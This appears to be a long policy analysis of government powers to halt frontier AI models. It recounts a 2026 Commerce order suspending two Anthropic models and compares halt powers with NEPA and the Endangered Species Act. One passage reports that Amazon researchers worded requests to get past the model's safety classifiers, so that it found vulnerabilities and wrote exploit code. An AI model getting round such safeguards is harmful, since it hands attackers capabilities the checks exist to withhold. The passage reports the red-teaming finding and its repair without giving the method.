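Both cases suggest that the government could halt a training run for a few months without compensating the owner. Repeated or open-ended orders would be more likely to require compensation, because courts consider how much the owner has lost and what it could reasonably have expected. But a successful claim usually brings money years later and does not end the halt. If Congress wants officials to consider the losses a false alarm would cause, it will have to provide for compensation by statute.

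A developer's best chance of ending a halt quickly may be to challenge the government's evidence. The Trump administration recently tried to stop construction of offshore wind farms on national security grounds, and five courts blocked it, Diamond reports. Judges generally defer to officials on security, but less so when the stated reason looks like a cover for another policy. An agency that halted an AI model would have a much stronger case if it had tested the model beforehand, recorded the results and explained why a narrower order would not work.

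## The first use: the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use two of its AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls 18 days later, on 30 June. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

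Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. It released Fable to the public on 9 June with several layers of protection. These included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block any that appear to seek or give help with hacking.

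### Informal requests and a voluntary order

Since the spring, officials had been trying to influence who could use Mythos, without issuing a formal order. Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April. It could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. Anthropic gave it to 12 organisations and then about 40 more, so that they could repair their systems before criminals had similar tools. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported that the White House told the company at the end of April that it opposed adding about 70 others. Officials were worried about security and whether Anthropic had enough computing capacity. The company replied that "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

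The administration later approved a list of 111 organisations, but Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that this damaged trust, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out. A source close to Anthropic said that it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

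The White House was also preparing a more formal process. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity in May, but he called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning with objections. The draft would have let the government examine a new model for 90 days before its release. Sacks dropped his opposition after officials cut this to 30 days, according to media reports cited in the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

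*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary system. A developer could ask whether its model's hacking ability made it a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA would decide. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received the model, and work with officials to choose those partners.

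One section of the order states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing system. But a later section preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the order was signed.

### How a limit on foreigners became a shutdown

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable soon after its release. Its researchers found a way to word requests that got past some of the safeguards. Fable then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic promptly. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model, not just Anthropic's.

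The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic received. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source at the company who said that officials called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which they did not explain. An official said that the administration had already spent hours that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable. The Korean outlet Digital Today, relaying a Politico report, said that Anthropic had rejected a request to withdraw the models voluntarily within 24 hours. Either way, the order came only about a day after Jassy called Bessent.

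Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access by about 10 p.m. The order took effect immediately and covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Checking customers' nationality would have been hard even with more time, because many businesses connect a model to their own software, which automatically sends requests for staff Anthropic never deals with.

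The Commerce Department intended to shut the models down worldwide, and it used a law about foreigners to do so. A US official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night after realising that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

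### Whether the danger was real

The government's public case rests mainly on officials' descriptions. Sacks, who still advised the administration, said that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw Fable (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

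Anthropic tested how much the bypass would help an attacker. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration code. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents.

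If Anthropic's tests are right, the demonstration gave attackers almost nothing new. The tests don't show whether a variation on the bypass could have unlocked the abilities that set Fable apart from weaker models. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. That could justify treating the same behaviour more seriously in Fable, but only if the government had grounds to think the bypass could be extended to more dangerous tasks, and it has published no evidence of this.

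Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the danger, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public. But it named the models it had compared, so Amazon or the government could repeat the tests. The danger from this bypass looks small on the public evidence, though classified tests might show otherwise.

A US official said that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the NSA had rejected Anthropic's first changes as inadequate. But Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Both statements could be true, because safeguards that stop most attacks may still have a specific weakness that needs fixing.

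The standard for a safe model was also unclear. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, but many security experts say that every current model's safeguards can be bypassed in some way. Anthropic argued that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, the same rule would stop nearly all new releases from every frontier developer. A workable trigger for an order would have to distinguish bypasses by how much harm they make possible.

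### The repair and the price of release

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed selected organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), left the restrictions on Fable in place. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and institutions regained access.

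Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. This makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who would use the model, because they could approve each Mythos user but not each member of the public. It also suggests that the original order was too broad. Mythos already went only to selected partners, and Amazon's researchers had bypassed safeguards on Fable, so the department could have removed only the partners it distrusted.

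For Fable, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. Some users complained of worse performance within days of Fable's return, according to *Fable's return and fallout*, from DeepLearning.AI. The extra blocking might explain some of those complaints.

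The conditions for lifting the controls went well beyond fixing this bypass. According to DW, Lutnick wrote in his final letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for these two models and future ones. The department could reimpose restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for joint research.

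Some of these promises may well improve safety. But the government obtained them while it was keeping Anthropic's best products off the market, and no statute limited what it could ask for. A halt power with written criteria for lifting a halt would make it harder for the government to use an emergency to settle other matters.

Anthropic and several other companies, Amazon among them, also began drafting a common scale for the severity of bypasses. It would score four things:

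- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker models;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

Amazon's bypass would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests were right. A scale like this could give a halt law a more precise trigger, but the companies drafting the scale would benefit from lenient thresholds, so officials should set them.

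### Effects on users and other developers

Anthropic said the order recalled a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Most had been able to use Fable for only three days, so few could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Switching still took work for some businesses. Greenberg Traurig advised them to check, before switching, that a substitute complied with their contracts, data rules and validation procedures.

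Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* reports that one customer, Legion LegalTech, said it had built its platform around Fable and that each day without the model eroded its ability to survive. Legion was suing the government at the time, so it had reason to stress the damage.

Security teams had a stronger complaint. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported that more than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives wrote to the government that its action had "taken the best models away from defenders". The shutdown kept Fable from attackers as well as defenders, so its overall effect on security is uncertain. Losing Mythos mostly hurt defenders, because Anthropic had chosen that model's users for defensive work.

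Anthropic's foreign employees could not use Mythos for two weeks. Rozenshtein warned that restricting them might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Anthropic finished the new classifier anyway, but the restriction may have slowed the work.

The order may also have affected OpenAI, although the government never sent it such a letter. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. Officials might have made the same request under Executive Order 14409 without the dispute over Fable, but OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that refused.

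None of these accounts gives a figure for the total cost or for the number of attacks the shutdown prevented, and most come from people who wanted the order lifted. They also concern access to finished models. The order did not require Anthropic to stop training, leave chips idle or surrender checkpoints, and anyone could try to use Fable and see that the company had complied. The case is therefore weak evidence about the cost of halting a training run or whether officials could confirm that one had stopped. It is better evidence about how quickly the government can act, since it took about a day to go from a warning to a shutdown and 18 days to lift the controls.

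### An uncertain legal basis

The Commerce Department imposed the restriction through an "is informed" letter, like the one it sent Nvidia in 2022. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, and a statute on interim controls for emerging technology. Freifeld of Reuters, who saw a copy, reported that Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in such countries would obtain the models. Yet the restriction also covered people such as a British nurse or a Canadian student, and the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

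A more basic question is whether a company exports anything when a foreigner uses its model over the internet. Rozenshtein considers three things the government might claim to control. The weights fit export law best, but they stay on Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would mainly affect foreign employees. Some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyber weapon. Controlling all use of the model is the hardest to justify, because export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software online. In January, the House passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law did not adequately cover it.

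The government's best reply is probably that a rival could send the model a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers. Harvard Law Review compares this with software in machine-readable form. The rules do not treat giving such software to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though skilled engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it. By analogy, a conversation with a model would not be an export just because someone could copy the model through its answers.

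Rozenshtein still thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, but Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Bullock's view seems more accurate for a ban this wide. An order limited to the weights, or to users in the listed countries, would have been easier to defend.

Anthropic complied, but its customer Legion brought the first legal challenge on 23 June. According to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), Legion invoked the major questions doctrine and argued that the order went beyond every statute that might support it. The department lifted the controls a week later, which removed most of the practical reason for a court to rule quickly.

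### The same dispute under the FRONTIER Act

On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, asks what evidence supported the order, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first, and what would persuade the department to restore access. Two of the signatories, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later.

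Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would have required the department to answer several of these questions at the start. Suppose Lutnick had served a provisional order under it on 12 June and both models were above the bill's computing threshold. The order would have had to describe the danger, any known fix and the criteria for lifting the restrictions. Congress would have received a copy by 15 June. If Anthropic had asked for a hearing on 13 June, a decision would have been due by 13 July, and the provisional order could have lasted until 27 July.

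The actual controls ended on 30 June, well before either date. A provisional order ending the same day would have been over before ordinary court review began.

Applying for rescission would have been faster. If Anthropic had applied on Monday 15 June, the Secretary would have had to answer by 29 June, one day before the controls ended. The Act might therefore have done little to shorten the shutdown, unless clear criteria had helped Anthropic finish the repair sooner.

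The bill might have prevented the order altogether. For a cyber weapon, it is triggered only by help that is not publicly available, and Anthropic found that public models could provide the same help. The government would have needed evidence that the bypass exposed something more dangerous. But Lutnick referred to foreign military intelligence in his letter, so the department might still have argued that the Act did not apply.

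Rasser proposes a 72-hour emergency review before any temporary order, with a written finding within 30 days. A narrow bypass might require only a repair and monitoring. A review that began when Jassy called Bessent would have ended on 14 June and could have checked Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. But Fable would have stayed online for up to three days, and the danger might have been real.

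### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework required by Executive Order 14409 in early August, an official told CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House does not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Companies can submit closed models for review, and by its own terms the framework does not restrict open models once their developers have released them.

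The campaign group Protect Democracy sued to see the policy and received 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these revealed the policy only "very partly". In October, Conner still could not determine which models the framework covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing those models with other governments. A company outside the process would struggle to know how to avoid an order like the one in June.

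How voluntary the system is depends on what happens to a company that declines to take part. Liu (2026) points out in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* that Executive Order 14409 carries no enforceable punishment. But in his June letter, Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties under export law. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's process. His remark supports the view in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only, at least for companies that believe the government would use those tools again.

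The independence of the testers is also in doubt. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre's judgement had affected when Fable could return. In a similar dispute now, a developer would have more reason to suspect that politics had influenced the technical findings.

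## Environmental review statutes: how they delay projects and what that teaches

The June order against Anthropic is a single case that lasted 18 days, so it can't show how a power to stop work develops over decades. US environmental law has a much longer record. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a project before they build, fund or approve it. NEPA does not forbid any project, however harmful, but it has held up railways, power lines and forest work for years. Members of both parties in Congress have voted to limit it.

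### From proposal to lawsuit

NEPA covers only federal actions, such as building a dam, paying for a road or granting a permit. A company that trains a model in its own data centre does not normally need a federal decision, so no review takes place. A government-run project to build advanced AI would need a review, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *So You Want to Ignore an Environmental Law* (2025) points out.

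A review can have up to six steps:

1. The agency checks whether the action belongs to a "categorical exclusion", a class of actions that it has already judged to have no significant effect. If so, the action can normally go ahead.
2. If no exclusion applies and the effects are uncertain, the agency writes a short study called an environmental assessment. The review ends there if the agency finds no significant effect, or if it adds measures that make the effect insignificant.
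3. If the effects are likely to be significant, the agency announces that it will prepare an environmental impact statement, a much more detailed study, and asks the public what to examine.
4. The agency publishes a draft that compares the proposal with alternatives, including doing nothing. The public has traditionally had 45 days to comment.
5. The agency responds to the comments, publishes the final statement and then issues a "record of decision" that approves or rejects the project.
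6. Opponents can challenge the result in a federal court. They can also challenge an exclusion or a short assessment.

Very few actions go through all six. *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) estimates that agencies carried out about 51,300 reviews a year between 2001 and 2013, of which about 48,700 were exclusions and 2,560 were short assessments. Agencies also published 513 draft or final impact statements a year. Only the last figure is a count, because the government kept no central record of the shorter reviews.

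Even the shorter forms of review can be slow. Some agencies approve an exclusion in a day or two, but the Forest Service reported an average of 177 days. Assessments took one to 18 months, depending on the agency.

### How a duty to study can stop a project

A judge who finds a study inadequate can cancel the approval or issue an injunction, and either one stops the work until the agency has done a better study. The judge cannot order the agency to choose a less harmful project, so the agency may approve the same project unchanged after the new study.

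Lawsuits over environmental review can delay a project for years, as happened with a planned 88-mile railway in Utah that would carry crude oil from the Uinta Basin to the national network. The federal board responsible for railways wrote an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages and approved the line in December 2021. Environmental groups and a Colorado county sued, and an appeals court cancelled the approval, finding that the board had not properly studied the oil drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in May 2025. Construction still had not begun, according to the opinion reproduced in Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*.

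Delay can also harm the environment. In 2012 the Forest Service finished the paperwork for the Smokey Project, which would have thinned trees and burned undergrowth on about 7,000 acres of a California forest to reduce the risk of wildfire. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Procedural Hangover* recounts that a conservation group sued in 2013 to protect the northern spotted owl. In February 2017 a court ruled that the agency had not properly considered the owl's habitat, and stopped the project. The court lifted the injunction in March 2018, after the agency supplied more information. In 2020 the largest fire in California's history burned the whole site.

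The Breakthrough Institute, which campaigns for faster permitting, thinks the delay probably did the owl more harm than the project could have done, but admits that nobody can determine how much the thinning would have helped. The injunction lasted 13 months and ended more than two years before the fire, so the court order alone does not explain why the work had hardly started when the fire came. The agency may have waited for the appeal, which it won in June 2019, or had other reasons.

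Agencies can slow down for fear of lawsuits even when nobody has sued them. Officials know that opponents will look for any effect or alternative the study left out, so they try to cover everything. Ruple and Race found that agencies that spent less time on their environmental impact statements faced more lawsuits. The Federal Highway Administration took more than seven years on average (Saren 2025, *Using AI in NEPA Review*) and faced only 30% of the lawsuits that its share of impact statements would predict. That may be because highways provoke fewer lawsuits than logging does. But if long studies do deter lawsuits, an agency has a good reason to be slow, especially since the applicant bears most of the burden of waiting.

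### How long reviews take

The best figures come from *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), by the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA. The report covers 1,903 final statements and measures the time from the first public notice to the final statement.

| Final statements published in | Finished within two years | Median time |
|---|---|---|
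| 2013–2016 | 21% | 3.5 years |
| 2017–2020 | 27% | 3.1 years |
| 2021–2024 | 39% | 2.4 years |

The median for 2024 alone was 2.2 years. Fifteen of the 1,903 statements took between 13 and 14 years. In 1981 the Council predicted that agencies could finish most statements within 12 months, but only 118 of the 1,903 were finished that quickly.

These figures could overstate or understate how long reviews take. The Council did not subtract periods when work stopped, for instance because an applicant changed its plans or ran out of money. It left out reviews that agencies had cancelled and could not include unfinished ones, so some of the worst delays may be missing. The count also starts at the public notice, although agencies often do a lot of work before then.

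Environmental impact statements average more than 1,000 pages, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity, and those for solar and wind projects are the longest. Ruple and Race cite estimates that preparing a typical statement costs between $250,000 and $2 million. That is little compared with the cost of a large project, so the delay usually matters much more than the price of the study.

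### How often opponents sue, and how often they win

Ruple and Race counted 1,499 court opinions from a 13-year period and concluded that opponents took only one in 450 decisions to court. The Foundation for American Innovation objects that this is an average over all reviews, most of which are minor. The Breakthrough Institute's data support the objection. Full impact statements make up about 1% of reviews, but in its study they accounted for 37% of district court rulings and 42% of appeals court rulings.

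Ruple and Race's total comes to about 115 opinions a year. If 40% of them concerned impact statements, courts ruled on about 46 statements a year, or nearly one in five of the roughly 240 final statements that agencies published annually. This is a rough estimate, and the true figure may be lower because the two studies cover different periods and one statement can lead to several rulings. The rate for the large projects that people usually have in mind when they complain about NEPA is still likely to be far higher than one in 450.

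Agencies win most environmental review cases. In the Breakthrough Institute's study of more than 1,400 cases, courts found a legal flaw and required the agency to revise its work in 26% of rulings. Its earlier study, *Understanding NEPA Litigation*, covered 387 appeals from 2013 to 2022, and agencies won about 80% of them. *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, reviewed 32 appeals court decisions from 2025. Agencies won 22 outright, lost three and had mixed results in six.

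Winning in court takes time. The median project in the larger Breakthrough study spent one year and seven months in court, and 7% of projects spent more than six years there. The Institute's appeals study gives an average of 4.2 years, but that period starts when the agency publishes its review, which may be long before anyone sues.

In *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (Legal Planet, 2025), the environmental law scholar Eric Biber criticised the larger study. The study missed lawsuits that never produced a decision in the main legal database, and these may have ended sooner than the rest. It also did not count projects that opponents could have challenged but did not. Biber's most important objection is that a low success rate does not show that lawsuits are frivolous. People choose which cases to bring and which to settle, so the rate depends on both the cost of suing and the quality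 of the agency's work.

### Whether review improves decisions

Much of the evidence for NEPA's benefits comes from individual cases. In the late 1990s the Energy Department prepared an impact statement for the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. The department had a duty to listen to outsiders, and commenters on the draft raised the danger of wildfire, which the experts in charge had neglected. The department then studied the danger, and the laboratory cut back trees around some of its buildings. In May 2000 a wildfire burned thousands of acres of the laboratory's land, but the buildings that held nuclear material survived.

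James Watkins, Energy Secretary under the first President Bush, told Congress in 1992 that there had been great pressure to choose a new technology for producing tritium, a material for nuclear weapons, and that the choice would have been wrong. "Thank God for NEPA," he said, because the review had given the department time to reconsider.

Some broader evidence points the same way. In 2016, John Ruple and Mark Capone examined impact statements for oil and gas fields in the Mountain West and found that agencies tended to approve plans that, by the agencies' own predictions, would do less damage than the original proposals. Agencies also often reduce a project's damage to avoid writing a full statement. Biber points out that the threat of a lawsuit may improve projects that never reach court, an effect that studies of lawsuits can't measure.

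The harm to projects that would help the environment is better documented. Forest management attracted more lawsuits than any other type of project in the larger Breakthrough study, and litigation added more than two years to the review process. Courts halted work in nearly one in four rulings on projects to clear flammable vegetation. ACORE, a renewable energy trade group, looked at large projects in a federal programme meant to speed up permits. Half of those that had taken longer than 4.5 years were power lines, which renewable energy needs. Renewable projects themselves, such as solar and wind farms, move through review faster than average, according to *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court*.

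The Center for Progressive Reform argues that environmental review is rarely the main cause of a project's delay. Lack of money and local opposition can also delay a project. To settle the argument, researchers would need to compare similar projects with and without a review and follow them until it was clear what damage each had done, which nobody has done on a large scale.

### Emergencies and the Navy's sonar

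An environmental impact statement can take two years, which is too long to wait after a flood or an oil spill. From 1978, the Council on Environmental Quality's rules let agencies make "alternative arrangements" with the Council in an emergency, which usually meant acting first and studying the effects later. The exception covered only actions necessary to control the immediate effects of the emergency. Agencies used it a few dozen times in four decades, including to repair public services in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina.

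The Navy tried to use this exception in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). It had planned 14 training exercises off southern California between February 2007 and January 2009, using powerful sonar to practise finding submarines. It wrote only a short assessment, although that assessment predicted about 170,000 disturbances of marine mammals. A district judge ordered the Navy to take precautions, such as turning the sonar off when a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards. The Council on Environmental Quality then declared an emergency and approved alternative arrangements that would have let the Navy train without the strictest precautions. The judge rejected the arrangements because the only new development was the court's own order.

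The Supreme Court lifted the two restrictions the Navy had challenged. It held that opponents who want an injunction before a full trial must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. It also held that the public interest in trained crews clearly outweighed the harm the opponents had alleged. The Court did not decide whether the Navy had broken NEPA or whether the emergency was genuine. When it ruled, the exercises had only about two months left.

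Officials have since extended the idea of alternative arrangements from emergencies such as floods to ordinary commercial projects. In April 2025 the Interior Department relied on President Trump's declared energy emergency to offer energy and mining projects a full environmental impact statement in about 28 days.

### A statute that does forbid

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 goes further than NEPA. It bars federal agencies from any action likely to threaten the survival of a protected species. Both laws held up the Tellico Dam in Tennessee. In 1972 a court stopped work on the dam because its builder, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), had not written an adequate impact statement. The TVA wrote a better one, and work resumed in 1973. That year a biologist found a small fish, the snail darter, in the stretch of river that the dam would flood, a problem that further study could not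 solve.

In *TVA v. Hill* (1978) the Supreme Court ruled that the TVA could not complete the dam, although it was almost finished and the government had already spent more than $100 million on it. The Court read the Act as a decision by Congress to save species "whatever the cost", so judges had no authority to weigh the survival of the fish against the money.

Congress responded by creating the Endangered Species Committee, a panel of senior officials that can exempt a project if at least five of its seven members agree. In 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico, because even the small cost of finishing the dam exceeded its benefits. Congress then exempted the dam through a clause in a spending bill. In 2025 the Yale biologist Thomas Near and his colleagues concluded that the snail darter was an eastern population of another fish, not a separate species. If they are right,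 the halt rested on a scientific mistake that went undiscovered for about 50 years.

The committee rarely met after that, but on 31 March 2026 it exempted oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico. It met for about 15 minutes and voted unanimously, according to *Don’t let Trump and Big Oil wipe out endangered species* (Wyner, 2026), a page from the campaign group Earthjustice Action. In June a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit over the government's analysis of the danger to wildlife because the exemption had made the case moot (Farah, 2026, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*), so the court never decided whether the analysis was sound.

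An absolute ban puts pressure on governments to allow exemptions, and those exemptions need safeguards. In 1979 the committee examined Tellico's costs and benefits closely. A 15-minute meeting leaves little room for that, even if staff did most of the work beforehand. A law that halted every AI model above some level of danger would face similar pressure for exemptions, particularly if a halted model was valuable to the armed forces.

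### Reforms since 2023

Congress first set deadlines for NEPA reviews in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023. Agencies now have two years for an impact statement and one year for an assessment, and must limit most statements to 150 pages, not counting appendices. An agency can extend a deadline after consulting the applicant. If it misses a deadline without extending it, the applicant can ask a court to set a new date, normally within 90 days, but the project has no approval in the meantime. It is too early to credit the Act with shorter reviews, because review times were already falling before 2023 and agencies had started many of the statements they published in 2024 before the deadlines existed.

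The Utah railway case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, changed how courts review these studies. Judges must now give agencies "substantial deference" on what a study should cover, according to Howe's *Supreme Court limits scope of environmental review*. Agencies need not study separate projects, such as the oil wells that the railway would serve. All eight participating justices agreed on the result, but three did so on the narrower ground that the board had no power to reject a railway because of what other people would do with the oil. A project also no longer has to lose its approval while the agency corrects a flawed review, according to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*.

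In January 2026 the Council finished removing its government-wide NEPA rules, including the one on emergencies. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Council reasoned that its authority to bind other agencies came from a 1977 executive order, which President Trump had revoked. Agencies still had to follow their own rules. Many of these were decades old and conflicted with the 2023 amendments, according to Harvard EELP's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*. Removing rules can therefore make a process less predictable for a time.

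The newest change is the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Trump signed on 3 December 2026. Geman (2026), in *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*, reported that it limits the duration of lawsuits and the scope and length of reviews. It also makes issued permits harder to revoke, which Democrats and renewable energy companies wanted after the Trump administration obstructed their projects. The law set unions and the clean energy industry against environmental and tribal groups, according to CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law*.

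The California Environmental Quality Act is stricter than NEPA because it also requires agencies to reduce a project's significant environmental damage where feasible. Opponents of new housing have often used it against housing in cities, which tends to cause less pollution than housing on the edge of town. In June 2025 Governor Newsom signed two bills that exempted most of this housing, as well as projects such as health clinics, day-care centres and firebreaks. If a housing project misses an exemption because it fails a single condition, the agency now has to study only the effects of that failure.

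### Lessons for halt powers

NEPA lets many people start the process that stops a project. Private organisations took part in 75% of the judgments in the larger Breakthrough study, and three groups appeared in 48% of the decisions on wildfire projects. A few determined opponents can therefore affect a whole field of work. Under the FRONTIER Act only federal officials could order a halt, which avoids this problem but also means that no outsider could force a reluctant official to act. A law could let outsiders submit evidence and require a short reply, without stopping the developer's work in the meantime.

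When an agency is late with a NEPA review, the applicant bears the consequences. The 2023 deadlines changed this only slightly, because a missed deadline allows the applicant to sue but does not automatically approve the project. A provisional halt order should instead lapse if officials fail to decide in time, as it would under the FRONTIER Act. But a developer could exploit such a deadline by withholding information until the order expired. The law could address this by pausing the deadline while officials wait for documents the developer has refused to provide.

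Opponents in a NEPA case only have to find an important gap in the study, not prove that the project is harmful, and a study of a large project almost always has gaps. A halted developer would face a similar problem if it had to prove that its model is safe in every respect, because officials could always ask for another test. The burden of proof should instead be on officials, who should have to prove the danger at the start and then say which tests would be enough to end the halt.

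Under NEPA, the deference to agencies in *Seven County* helps projects that the government has approved go ahead. If judges deferred as much to an official who had halted a model, the developer would have to stay stopped. Courts might even leave a badly reasoned order in force while the official wrote a better explanation. They could reasonably allow that for a few days when the danger looks serious, but not for months.

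Exclusions keep NEPA workable, because agencies could not write a long study for each of some 50,000 actions a year. A halt law could likewise exempt low-risk work in advance, such as studying a stored model on isolated machines. The exemption would need careful wording, because more than half of the NEPA lawsuits against the Forest Service alleged that it had wrongly avoided a fuller review, according to Saren. The term "low-risk" would invite the same kind of dispute, but inspectors could check a condition such as "no internet connection and no further training". California's rule for near misses would also be useful, because if a laboratory met every condition except one, officials could examine that problem and let the rest of the work continue.

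Courts would have to move much faster than they do under NEPA. A lawsuit of one year and seven months, already a long delay for a railway, is longer than most training runs. A model halted for that long might be obsolete by the time its developer won. The judge's decision therefore needs a deadline. A deadline for filing lawsuits, a common proposal for NEPA, would achieve little because a halted company would sue at once.

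Officials tend to produce more paperwork when they expect a judge to look for gaps. Ruple and Race oppose strict deadlines and page limits because a rushed study is more likely to fail in court and cause further delay. A halt law could avoid this problem by matching the amount of evidence required to the length of the order. A few pages might justify a three-day halt, while a three-month order would need a full technical report.

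The Foundation for American Innovation's *Litigating the Future* (2025) predicts that AI will help private parties more than agencies in the slowest parts of a NEPA review, which are drafting, answering comments and defending decisions in court. This advantage would be especially large for an AI developer, which could use its own models to produce thousands of pages of objections overnight. A small government office might have to answer them within days.

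### Whether AI rules would go the same way

People who oppose AI regulation can point to NEPA as a warning. Congress passed a short statute that told agencies to consider environmental effects before acting. Over the following decades, judges demanded more analysis and cautious officials wrote longer reviews, until the process took years. In *Seven County*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh described this as a "legislative acorn" that had grown into a "judicial oak". Congress hadn't voted for this expansion, and it sometimes harmed the environment the law was meant to protect. An AI safety law might grow in the same way until it mainly obstructed useful work, including research that makes AI safer.

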